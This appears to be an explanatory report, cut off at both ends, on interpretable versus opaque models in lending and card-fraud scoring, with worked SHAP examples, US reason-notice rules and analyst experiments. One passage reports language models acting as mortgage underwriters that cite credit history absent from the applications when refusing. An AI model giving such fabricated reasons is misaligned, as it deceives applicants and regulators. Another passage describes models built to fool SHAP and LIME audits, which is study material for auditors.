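She expects one to exist because, when data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to follow. The FICO results fit this idea, since a neural network, a collection of trees and a simple points system all scored within a percentage point of one another.

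The argument makes it likely that a good interpretable model exists, but somebody still has to find it. Rudin grants that finding one can take more computing and expertise than training a black box, and that many organisations lack the staff. A firm that never looked could truthfully say it knew of no alternative. Regulators would also have to decide how small a difference in performance counts as equal, and how complicated a model can be before it stops being interpretable.

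Rudin's weaker proposal avoids some of these problems. Firms that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This would make firms try those methods and let other people judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of understanding.

Rudin also thinks interpretability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and fixing them. Contests like FICO's don't measure this benefit because every team works with the same fixed data.

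### What later comparisons found

Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou compared opaque and interpretable models on 90 public datasets from many fields. The best opaque model beat the best interpretable one on 62 of them (69%). The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a popular account of the same research, is more favorable to interpretable models. It says firms could use one "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets, which can only be true if small losses do not count.

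The three researchers counted a model as interpretable only if it had no more than seven elements, such as rules or coefficients. This strict limit would exclude Duke's model. Their results therefore show how much accuracy very small models lose, and additive models may well do better. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off.

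Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In tasks that sort cases into two classes, as in credit and fraud, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not help predict which would perform best. A firm that gets disappointing results from one interpretable method has therefore not shown that interpretability reduces accuracy. It needs to try several, and some of those that produce the simplest models take much longer to train.

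*Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) compares an explainable boosting machine with XGBoost on a public set of 284,807 European card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The explainable boosting machine had a recall of 75.5% and a precision of 98.8%, against 73.6% and 97.6% for XGBoost. These percentages are consistent with a test on 110 frauds in which the explainable boosting machine caught 83 with one false alarm and XGBoost caught 81 with two. A difference of two frauds is too small to show which model is better, and the team had set out to improve the explainable boosting machine.

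The same data also show the limits of an interpretable model. The publishers had replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical combinations of the original ones to protect privacy, so an analyst could read the curve for "V17" without learning anything about why a payment looked suspicious.

The strongest recent evidence for opaque models in lending comes from pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives the network its past loans and their outcomes along with a new application, and the network predicts the result without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Two of the newest pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their advantage was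 largest where there were few past loans or where defaults were rare.

Small lenders and new loan products therefore have the best case for an opaque model, since they have too little history to learn good curves from. But they also give up a lot of transparency, because a pretrained network produces no scorecard for a credit officer to read, and each prediction depends on the lender's past borrowers as well as on what the network learned from other tables. Baesens and colleagues suggest that using one such model for several kinds of risk could simplify validation and monitoring, which would partly offset the loss of transparency.

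The accuracy gap thus depends heavily on the data. On FICO's data, Duke's model had no gap, and IBM reported one of about two percentage points for its two rules. A bank has to measure the gap on its own data, with enough cases to tell a real difference from chance.

### What half a percentage point is worth

Suppose the invented lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and an opaque model is half a percentage point more accurate than its best interpretable one. The interpretable model then makes 500 more mistakes a year. The lender earns £600 on a good loan and loses £5,000 on a default, so the value of the opaque model depends on which mistakes it avoids.

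It also adds costs. The lender might need another validator at £100,000 a year, plus £50,000 for explanation software and testing. If it does not trust the explanations, it may also want staff to check each refusal. Checking 30,000 refusals at twenty minutes each would take 10,000 hours and cost £400,000 at £40 an hour.

| Share of the 500 mistakes that are loans to defaulters | Value of avoiding the mistakes | After extra validation | After extra validation and review |
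|---|---|---|---|
| None | £300,000 | £150,000 | −£250,000 |
| 10% | £520,000 | £370,000 | −£30,000 |
| 20% | £740,000 | £590,000 | £190,000 |
| All | £2,500,000 | £2,350,000 | £1,950,000 |

Under these assumptions, half a percentage point of accuracy is worth easily enough to pay for another validator, but may not be worth enough to pay people to check the refusals. A lender that skips this review saves £400,000 but leaves the risk with the refused applicants. Applicants can also lose from the interpretable model. In the 10% row, its extra mistakes include refusing loans to 450 people who would have repaid them.

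*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) uses a similar method for firms deciding which customers to target. It defines the cost of explanation as the profit a firm loses by switching from the best opaque policy to the best comprehensible one, and compares this with the expected penalty under the EU's data protection law. A firm that reasons this way will keep the opaque policy whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the lost profit.

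### Why firms choose opacity

Accuracy is only part of what firms consider. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty people who worked with AI in finance, including executives, developers and regulators. They asked each person to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to justify the ranking. Most treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using a system at all. Cost and speed limited what was practical, and whether colleagues would adopt a system depended on how easy it was to understand.

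Regulation made a large difference. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that financial firms "would just not get the approval" without explainability, and two other interviewees believed that European authorities did not allow black boxes for making decisions. In Asia, by contrast, one interviewee said that regulators rarely asked how models worked. Another described an opaque credit-scoring model at a bank there, which used unusual data such as app logins and cash-machine visits. The bank's credit card base grew by 40%, but that growth may owe more to the new data than to the opacity, because an interpretable model could have used the same data.

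The same interviewee had trouble explaining the model to business staff at the bank, who were used to regression coefficients and could not follow charts of SHAP values. The interviewee translated the values by hand into simple descriptions of how each feature affected the score. The staff time this takes is a cost of using an opaque model, though it is easy to leave out of the budget.

The sample was small and mostly European, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. A 2026 survey by the research firm FT Longitude reached 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, sponsored it. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents would be willing to use a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable model.

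The question assumed that opaque models give better results, so the answers show what bankers would accept in exchange, not whether the assumption is true. SAS and Microsoft also gain if banks worry about their controls, so the survey's other findings call for some caution. But they still matter to anyone who hopes oversight can make up for opacity. Only 19% of the banks monitored their models in real time for drift, meaning changes that can make a model less reliable, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crossed preset limits.

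## Credit refusals in the United States: turning a score into reasons

A US lender that uses an opaque model must still tell applicants why it refused them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s law against lending discrimination, gives them a right to the reasons. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the lender to be specific and to give the "principal reason(s)". A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. It has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the letter with the reasons, called an adverse action notice.

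The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must list it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The rules set no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

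The law therefore demands a faithful explanation, though it can be short and not very useful. It does not demand an interpretable model.

### Reason codes from a scorecard

Lenders usually explain refusals with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of employment". A scorecard makes the reasons easy to find. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors, giving safer borrowers more points, and refuses anyone whose total is below 120. To explain a refusal, it compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

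The CFPB accepts two reference groups: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 35 | 60 | 25 | 55 | 20 |
| Card use | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
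| Length of credit history | 30 | 27 | −3 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 122 | 37 | 135 | 50 |

Missed payments are the main reason for the refusal if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, but card use is the main reason if it compares the applicant with everyone. The lender can lawfully give either answer. Even when anyone can read the model, the lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. But the points come directly from the model, so an auditor can check the subtraction by hand.

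### How LIME and SHAP work

A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no fixed points for each feature that a lender could subtract, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Lenders can instead use LIME or SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to a score.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods. LIME generates artificial applicants similar to the real one and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the results, giving the most weight to the artificial applicants closest to the real one. The weights in the simple model serve as the explanation. This works well if the complex model behaves almost like a weighted sum near the applicant, and badly if its predictions change erratically there.

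SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference point, such as an average approved borrower. The method starts at the reference point and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the prediction. Because these changes depend on the order of the switches, the method averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

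Suppose the predicted risk of default is 0.10 at the reference point. It rises to 0.16 with the applicant's high card use alone, 0.20 with the missed payment alone, and 0.34 with both.

| Order of the switches | Added by card use | Added by the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18 |
| Missed payment first | 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
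| Average | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The two averages add up to 0.24, which is the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.34. The missed payment contributed more, so it becomes the main reason. For a model with n features, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction after switching the features in S to the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

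Two features need four predictions, but 87 features would need 2⁸⁷, or about 10²⁶, so software normally approximates the result. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) avoids approximation by grouping the features into six blocks, which takes only 64 predictions for each reference applicant. The result is exact but less specific. If the block for card debt ranks highest, the lender still does not know whether the main reason was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

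### What can go wrong

Changing the reference group can change the main reason, as it did with the scorecard. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with people who use their cards very little but sometimes pay late. The risk is 0.12 at the reference point, 0.24 with the applicant's card use, 0.18 with the missed payment and 0.34 with both. Card use accounts for 0.14 of the increase and the missed payment for 0.08, so card use becomes the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

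Both sets of values add up exactly, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence* points out that this does not show that the lender chose an appropriate reference group. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. Although the CFPB's two groups limit the choice, a lender could still pick whichever reference group gives the least embarrassing reasons.

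Correlated features cause a different problem when they split one reason into several. Suppose a model has three features that all record late payments, and SHAP gives each of them 0.05 and card use 0.09. Card use comes first on the list, even though late payments contributed 0.15 in total. The lender can fix this by adding up the SHAP values of related features before ranking them, but someone has to decide which features belong together.

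Switching features one at a time also creates applicants who could not exist, such as someone whose highest card balance of the year is below their average balance. In 2020, Dylan Slack and co-authors showed that a dishonest firm could exploit this. They built models that detected the artificial cases LIME and SHAP create and applied a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The explanations could then point to harmless features, so an auditor who saw only the explanations could have passed a model that discriminated by race.

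Simpler methods can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that ordinary data preparation, such as grouping values into ranges, can make a feature look less important. A firm could use this to play down the role of age, for example. It could also do so by accident, since modellers often group values for good reasons, as the Duke team did with the FICO data.

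Retraining may also cause instability. A lender can test for this by training the same model many times from different random starting points and comparing the resulting feature rankings. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) sets up such a test with 100 models of credit-card default.

### Tests of faithfulness can disagree

A lender that wants to check its explanations has to choose a test, and the tests can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One, sufficiency, keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives a similar output. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks how much the output changes.

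Suppose an applicant with high card use has missed a card payment and a car payment, and the predicted risk is 0.34. One explanation attributes this risk to the missed card payment and another to the high card use.

| Explanation | Risk with only this feature | Risk without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| High card use | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The missed card payment ranks first on sufficiency because on its own it brings the risk closest to 0.34. But removing it lowers the risk by only 0.01, while removing card use lowers it by 0.07, so card use ranks first on comprehensiveness. The missed card payment and the missed car payment carry much the same information, so removing only one of them barely changes the risk.

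Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" leaves some choices open, and that a firm should justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in its notices, which ranks possible sets of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. They find that the rules and purposes of the notices support some of the bank's choices, but others remain unresolved. A lender's statement that it has "validated" its reason codes therefore means little unless the lender also names the test it used.

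Some explanations are unfaithful by any definition. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models act as mortgage underwriters and gave them pairs of applications that were identical except for the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. When one model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, refused both versions, it cited credit history in 52.6% of cases for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for white ones. The applications contained no information about credit history. A lender that sent out those reasons under Regulation B would be naming a factor it had never considered.

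### Testing commercial tools on lending models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford ran the most detailed public test of explanation tools in lending. Funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. The team used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build models that predict credit-card default. An XGBoost model and a neural network used 652 features, while a logistic regression and a smaller neural network used 44.

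The XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.871, against 0.820 for the logistic regression. This gap is much larger than on the FICO data, but it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because the logistic regression used far fewer features and the team put less effort into tuning the simple models.

Blattner and colleagues picked 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk was above 10%, the cut-off for approval, and asked for the four features that did most to cause each refusal. Five companies that sell explanation tools sent answers, and the team added four sets of its own from free software. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the team compared the tools with one another and with features picked at random.

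They tested fidelity, their word for faithfulness, in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features and checked whether the model would refuse that person too. If it would approve them, something else must have mattered. Second, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also counted how many of the four features two tools had in common.

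| | SHAP, ranked by signed value | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Similar applicants whom the model would approve | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Refused applicants approved after changing the four features | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Features in common between two tools, out of four | 1.8 | 0.3 | |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Similar applicants whom the model would approve | 9% | 18% | 27% |
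| Refused applicants approved after changing the four features | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Features in common between two tools, out of four | 2.4 | 1.1 | |

For complex models, the best SHAP tools did far better than picking features at random, while LIME did only slightly better. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP at finding features whose improvement led to approval. This is consistent with how LIME works, since it fits a weighted sum and a logistic regression is close to one. Each method's column averages only three or four sets of answers, so small differences should not count for much.

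The way SHAP tools ranked features mattered a lot. The successful ones ranked features by how much they raised the applicant's risk. Others ranked them by the absolute size of their effect, whether it raised or lowered risk, and did worse on complex models. A tool of the second kind can list a long and spotless payment record as a reason for refusal because it had a large effect. A lender that buys such a tool without asking how it ranks features might send thousands of wrong notices.

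Even two good SHAP tools agreed on fewer than two of the four features for the complex models. Much of the disagreement was between closely related features, such as different measures of the same debts, and it shrank when the team grouped the features into broader categories. Lenders do similar grouping when they turn features into reason codes, but the team could not test that step because the data provider had hidden the names of some features. An accurate list of features can still lead to a misleading notice if the lender maps them to the wrong phrases.

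The companies also had to find a set of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. They suggested seven or eight changes on average for the simple models, but 62 for the XGBoost model and 137 for the large neural network, too many for any applicant to act on. When hundreds of features each have a small effect, four reasons can be accurate and still explain little of the refusal.

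These results weaken the claim that nobody can say how an opaque model reached its output. Some tools can find features that matter to a refusal, and the features that good tools pick also outperform closely related ones in the second test. But the tests cannot establish that the four features were the most important, which is what "principal reasons" means.

### The Apple Card investigation

The Apple Card complaint shows what happens when a firm can explain its decisions but does not explain them to its customers. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur took to Twitter to accuse Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and made the credit decisions, of sex discrimination. He said his wife had received a much lower credit limit than he had, even though they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience. Goldman Sachs raised both wives' limits within days.

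The New York State Department of Financial Services says in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) that it read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression analysis to compare applicants with equivalent credit characteristics, and found that women and men had similar results. It found no violation of fair lending law, either through deliberate discrimination or through neutral rules with unequal effects.

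When the regulator asked about the people who had complained, the bank identified the factors behind every decision, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. The spouses often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. Customer service had reportedly blamed "just the algorithm", but other people at the bank could find out more.

The New York State Department of Financial Services still criticised the bank's transparency. New cardholders had to wait six months to appeal against their credit limit, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. The bank also seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by the model's results. But it had broken no duty to explain, because the law required reasons for a refusal, not for a low limit on a new card. The woman whose case made the card notorious had no right to an adverse action notice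 for this reason.

The investigation supports the view that a regulator can check for discrimination by comparing outcomes, without relying on anyone's account of how the model works. But comparing people with equivalent credit records doesn't account for discrimination that shaped the records themselves. The regulator itself warned that credit records reflect past discrimination and that lawful scoring can perpetuate it. The regulator also didn't describe any test of whether the bank's explanations matched how the model worked.

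### The bureau's two circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may violate the act just by using a model so complex that the lender cannot state the reason for a refusal. A footnote in the circular also told lenders to "validate the accuracy" of explanation methods that approximate a model, as Blattner and colleagues note, but the circular did not specify how.

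Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms that come with Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. As The Financial Brand's *Banks* reports, the CFPB warned lenders not to use standard forms to misrepresent their reasons. For example, if a model marked an applicant down because of where they shop, the lender could not tick "insufficient income" as the nearest match. Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, said there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence".

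The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* list still included them in June 2026. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

The duty to give reasons survives the withdrawal of the circulars because Congress created it in the act. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific, and the official interpretation, which is not on the list of withdrawn documents, still requires them to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The regulation's appendix, in the version that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, still says that "proper use" of the sample forms satisfies the duty, but ticking a false reason would hardly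 count as proper use.

Lenders no longer have the bureau's explicit statement that complexity does not excuse a failure to give reasons, or its instruction to validate explanation methods. A lender could now argue that a rough approximation is accurate enough, but it would find it harder to argue that it need not give any reason.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

States have continued to act against lenders. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the settlement as part of a series of state cases that followed a reduction in federal enforcement. The state brought its claims under its own consumer protection law and treated violations of ECOA as unfair practices, so it did not need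 the withdrawn circulars. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest employees who turned down an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about an applicant's education, such as the default rate among former students of the same college, but the menu at times left some of them out. When the real reason was missing, employees allegedly picked another one.

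Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application "without insight" into what that model had done. If the allegation is true, the employee's review added only a guess about why the application was refused.

The menu problem had little to do with the model's complexity. Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with factors and weights that people had chosen. Staff could have identified the college default rate as a reason for a denial, but they could not have reported it if the menu didn't include it. An interpretable model makes accurate notices possible, but the rest of the process has to get those reasons into the letter.

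The settlement requires Earnest to adopt methods "to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting", and to make it possible to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice. Earnest must also document its algorithmic decisions and keep the records for four years. These terms go further than Regulation B, which lets a lender use an opaque model as long as the reasons are accurate. But they bind only Earnest, and the settlement does not define "interpretable". One reader could take the term to require a scorecard, while another might accept a large model with a SHAP chart.

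## Card-fraud scoring: millisecond decisions and the analysts who review them

A bank has a fraction of a second to accept or block a card payment, far less than the 30 days a US lender has to explain a refusal. *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection* (Jain, Kulkarni and Lin, 2025) argues that most explanation methods are too slow for live fraud detection, and that a system handling a million transactions a second could not explain each one. Whether speed forces a bank to leave its decisions unexplained depends on how long each step takes and when somebody needs the explanation.

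### Where the 200 milliseconds go

The bank that Mestre and colleagues profile has 200 milliseconds to prepare the features, compute the score and generate any explanation it wants at that moment.

To detect that the camera is the sixth purchase in an hour, the system has to keep running totals for every card and look them up.

Running 250 trees, each at most six tests deep, takes no more than 1,500 comparisons, which a modern processor finishes in well under a millisecond. Suppose every payment starts with a score of −7.13, which corresponds to the bank's overall fraud rate of 0.08%, and the trees add 8.20 for the camera. The total is 1.07, which the formula for additive models converts into a 74% chance of fraud.

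Explaining the score is manageable, though it takes several hundred times as much work as computing it. Exact SHAP values are normally impractical for 87 features, but a version called TreeSHAP uses a shortcut that works only for decision trees. Any path through one of these trees tests at most six features, so TreeSHAP can work out each feature's contribution within a tree and then add up the results from all the trees. The work grows roughly with the number of trees, times the endpoints in each, times the square of the depth, which for this model is 250 × 64 × 36, or 576,000 steps.

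Mestre and colleagues compare five methods using typical running times for data of this size. They did not time them at a bank.

| Method | Typical time | Use that Mestre and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Under 50 ms | Every payment |
| Similar past cases | About 60 ms | None |
| LIME | About 80 ms | None |
| Counterfactual | About 100 ms | Payments under dispute or review |
| Simple rules extracted from the whole model | Too slow for live use | Weekly report for compliance staff |

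A SHAP explanation may take a quarter of the 200-millisecond limit, and a counterfactual takes half. Mestre and colleagues warn that producing a counterfactual for every blocked payment could exceed the limit at busy times.

### Explaining after the decision

A bank can block a payment first and compute the reasons a second later, or when an analyst opens the case, because nobody reads an explanation within 200 milliseconds.

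Waiting also saves computing power, because the bank does not have to explain payments that nobody asks about. At 50 milliseconds each, explaining all 4.2 million daily payments would take about 58 hours of processor time a day. Explaining only the 3,930 or so that the model flags would take just over three minutes.

To explain a decision later, the bank has to save the 87 features as they stood at the time. The number of payments in the past hour, for example, will have changed by the next morning, so an explanation based on the new number would not reflect the data the model used. The bank also has to keep the old version of the model after retraining. Neither is expensive. At eight bytes per feature, the features for a full day's payments take up about 3 gigabytes.

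Jain and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which software gives routine cases a quick, ready-made explanation and reserves slower methods for high-value transactions under review. They report no tests of this design.

Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave a blocked payment unexplained. It is also a poor reason to choose an opaque model, because an additive model with 87 features only looks up 87 values and adds them, which takes less computation than running 250 trees. A bank might still prefer the trees because they catch more fraud, but it should then state that it is giving up interpretability for accuracy.

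### What a reason tells a fraudster

The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold explanations. A thief who received the counterfactual about the £120 limit would know what to try next, on that card and any other stolen card.

Thieves can also find a model's limits by trial and error. Suppose a thief knows only that the model starts blocking a certain kind of purchase somewhere between £0 and £800. By trying £400 first and then halving the range each time, the thief can narrow the limit to a £50 range in four attempts. But each attempt adds to the card's count of recent payments, which may raise the score, and gives the cardholder another chance to notice. If the firm explained its decisions precisely, the thief would learn the limit after one attempt, so secrecy makes the search slower and riskier.

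This argument justifies temporarily withholding some reasons from some people, but not from the bank's own analysts, its validators or its supervisor. The bank could give the cardholder fuller reasons after confirming their identity, although an identity check would not help when the customer is the fraudster. Until then, it could name a broad factor, such as an unusual location, and leave out the exact limit.

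It is hard to measure how much fraudsters would learn from detailed reasons. A bank would have to give detailed reasons to some suspected thieves and vague ones to others, then compare what they did next, and few banks would volunteer to do that.

Explanations can also leak information about a bank's customers. In the master's dissertation *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) tested whether an attacker could use SHAP values to tell if a particular transaction was in the model's training data. This can work because a model tends to behave a little differently on cases it has already seen. The attacker guessed correctly 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

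The dissertation protects the data by adding random noise to the SHAP values before releasing them. The attacker then did no better than chance, and eight of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten. The model caught fraud as well as before because the noise affected only the explanations. Adding noise to the model itself protected the data equally well but made the model useless.

The noise may have achieved less than this suggests. Gul and Homayounvala applied it to a model that three simulated banks had trained together without pooling their records, and joint training alone had already cut the attacker's success to 51.6%. They tested the attacker on 1,200 cases, where chance typically moves the result by about 1.4 percentage points, so the noise had hardly any leakage left to remove. The result also comes from a single run, on models they deliberately allowed to memorise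 their training data.

The attack requires the complete set of SHAP values, so it matters more to banks that exchange detailed explanations than to a cardholder who receives one sentence. Adding noise to the values is a defence, but it causes problems wherever the law requires accurate reasons. A lender that picked the top four factors from noisy values for a refusal letter might name one that had barely affected the decision.

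### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Analysts can see full explanations without these risks, so they are the most likely to benefit from them. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, worked with university researchers on two experiments to test whether they do. Both experiments used real orders from the same online retailer, the retailer's existing model, and the same three professional analysts. Online retailers have time for human review because they can hold an order before shipping it.

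In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts 1,300 orders for which the model's prediction was uncertain. In the first stage, the analysts saw only each order's details, such as the shipping address and payment history. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third an explanation of that score as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which explains models made of decision trees. Each listed six features in plain language, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it.

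| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

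The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover at least half of the lost accuracy, but this could be due to chance, because Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any explanation and the score alone.

The analysts were least convinced that LIME helped them decide faster. Its explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of them, so analysts could learn little from that feature about any particular order.

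The experiment also had a flaw that affected every condition. To get enough frauds to study, Jesus and colleagues chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, far more than the analysts saw in their normal work. Analysts who expect most orders to be legitimate will approve most of them, and the analysts in this experiment missed most of the fraud.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting. They kept the fraud rate at 15%, the actual rate among the reviewed orders, and let the analysts escalate doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They used 500 orders in each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds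 in the order's timestamp.

They also measured mistakes in money. In their calculation, letting a fraud through costs the retailer three times the value of the order, because it loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud. Refusing an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value, since some customers pay another way and most come back. An honest order that goes through is worth four times its value, including the customer's future purchases. Suppose analysts review 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. If they refuse ten honest customers and miss seven frauds, the retailer loses $800 on the refusals and $2,100 on the frauds. Together, that is 8.5% of the $34,000 that the 85 honest orders could have been worth.

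| What the analysts saw | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Recall | Orders escalated | Possible revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Details, score and LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
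| Details, score and random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 9.7% |

This time, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations, each of which counts as ten extra minutes. Adding real explanations slowed the analysts down, by 16 seconds an order with SHAP, and didn't significantly improve any measure of their decisions. Fake explanations led to similar results, so the analysts apparently gained nothing from the content of the real ones.

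Accuracy is as misleading a measure for analysts as it is for the model. An analyst who approved every order would be 85% accurate, higher than any accuracy figure in the table. But if fraudulent and honest orders were of similar value, approving everything would lose the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue, more than in any of the seven conditions.

The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations than with the score alone, but this may also be due to chance. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the gap between the score alone and SHAP is roughly eight frauds. An experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit or a small harm.

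Explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although losses were highest with LIME. They noticed that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information lower, but their decisions hardly changed. A bank that surveyed its analysts about a new explanation tool could therefore get enthusiastic responses even if the tool did not improve fraud detection.

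The second experiment casts doubt on two findings of the first, that scores make analysts less accurate and that explanations might undo this effect. But it involved three people at one retailer, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. Practice may explain some of the speed they gained after the first stage. Of the explanations, SHAP came first and the fake ones last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations altogether.

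### Explanations that persuade

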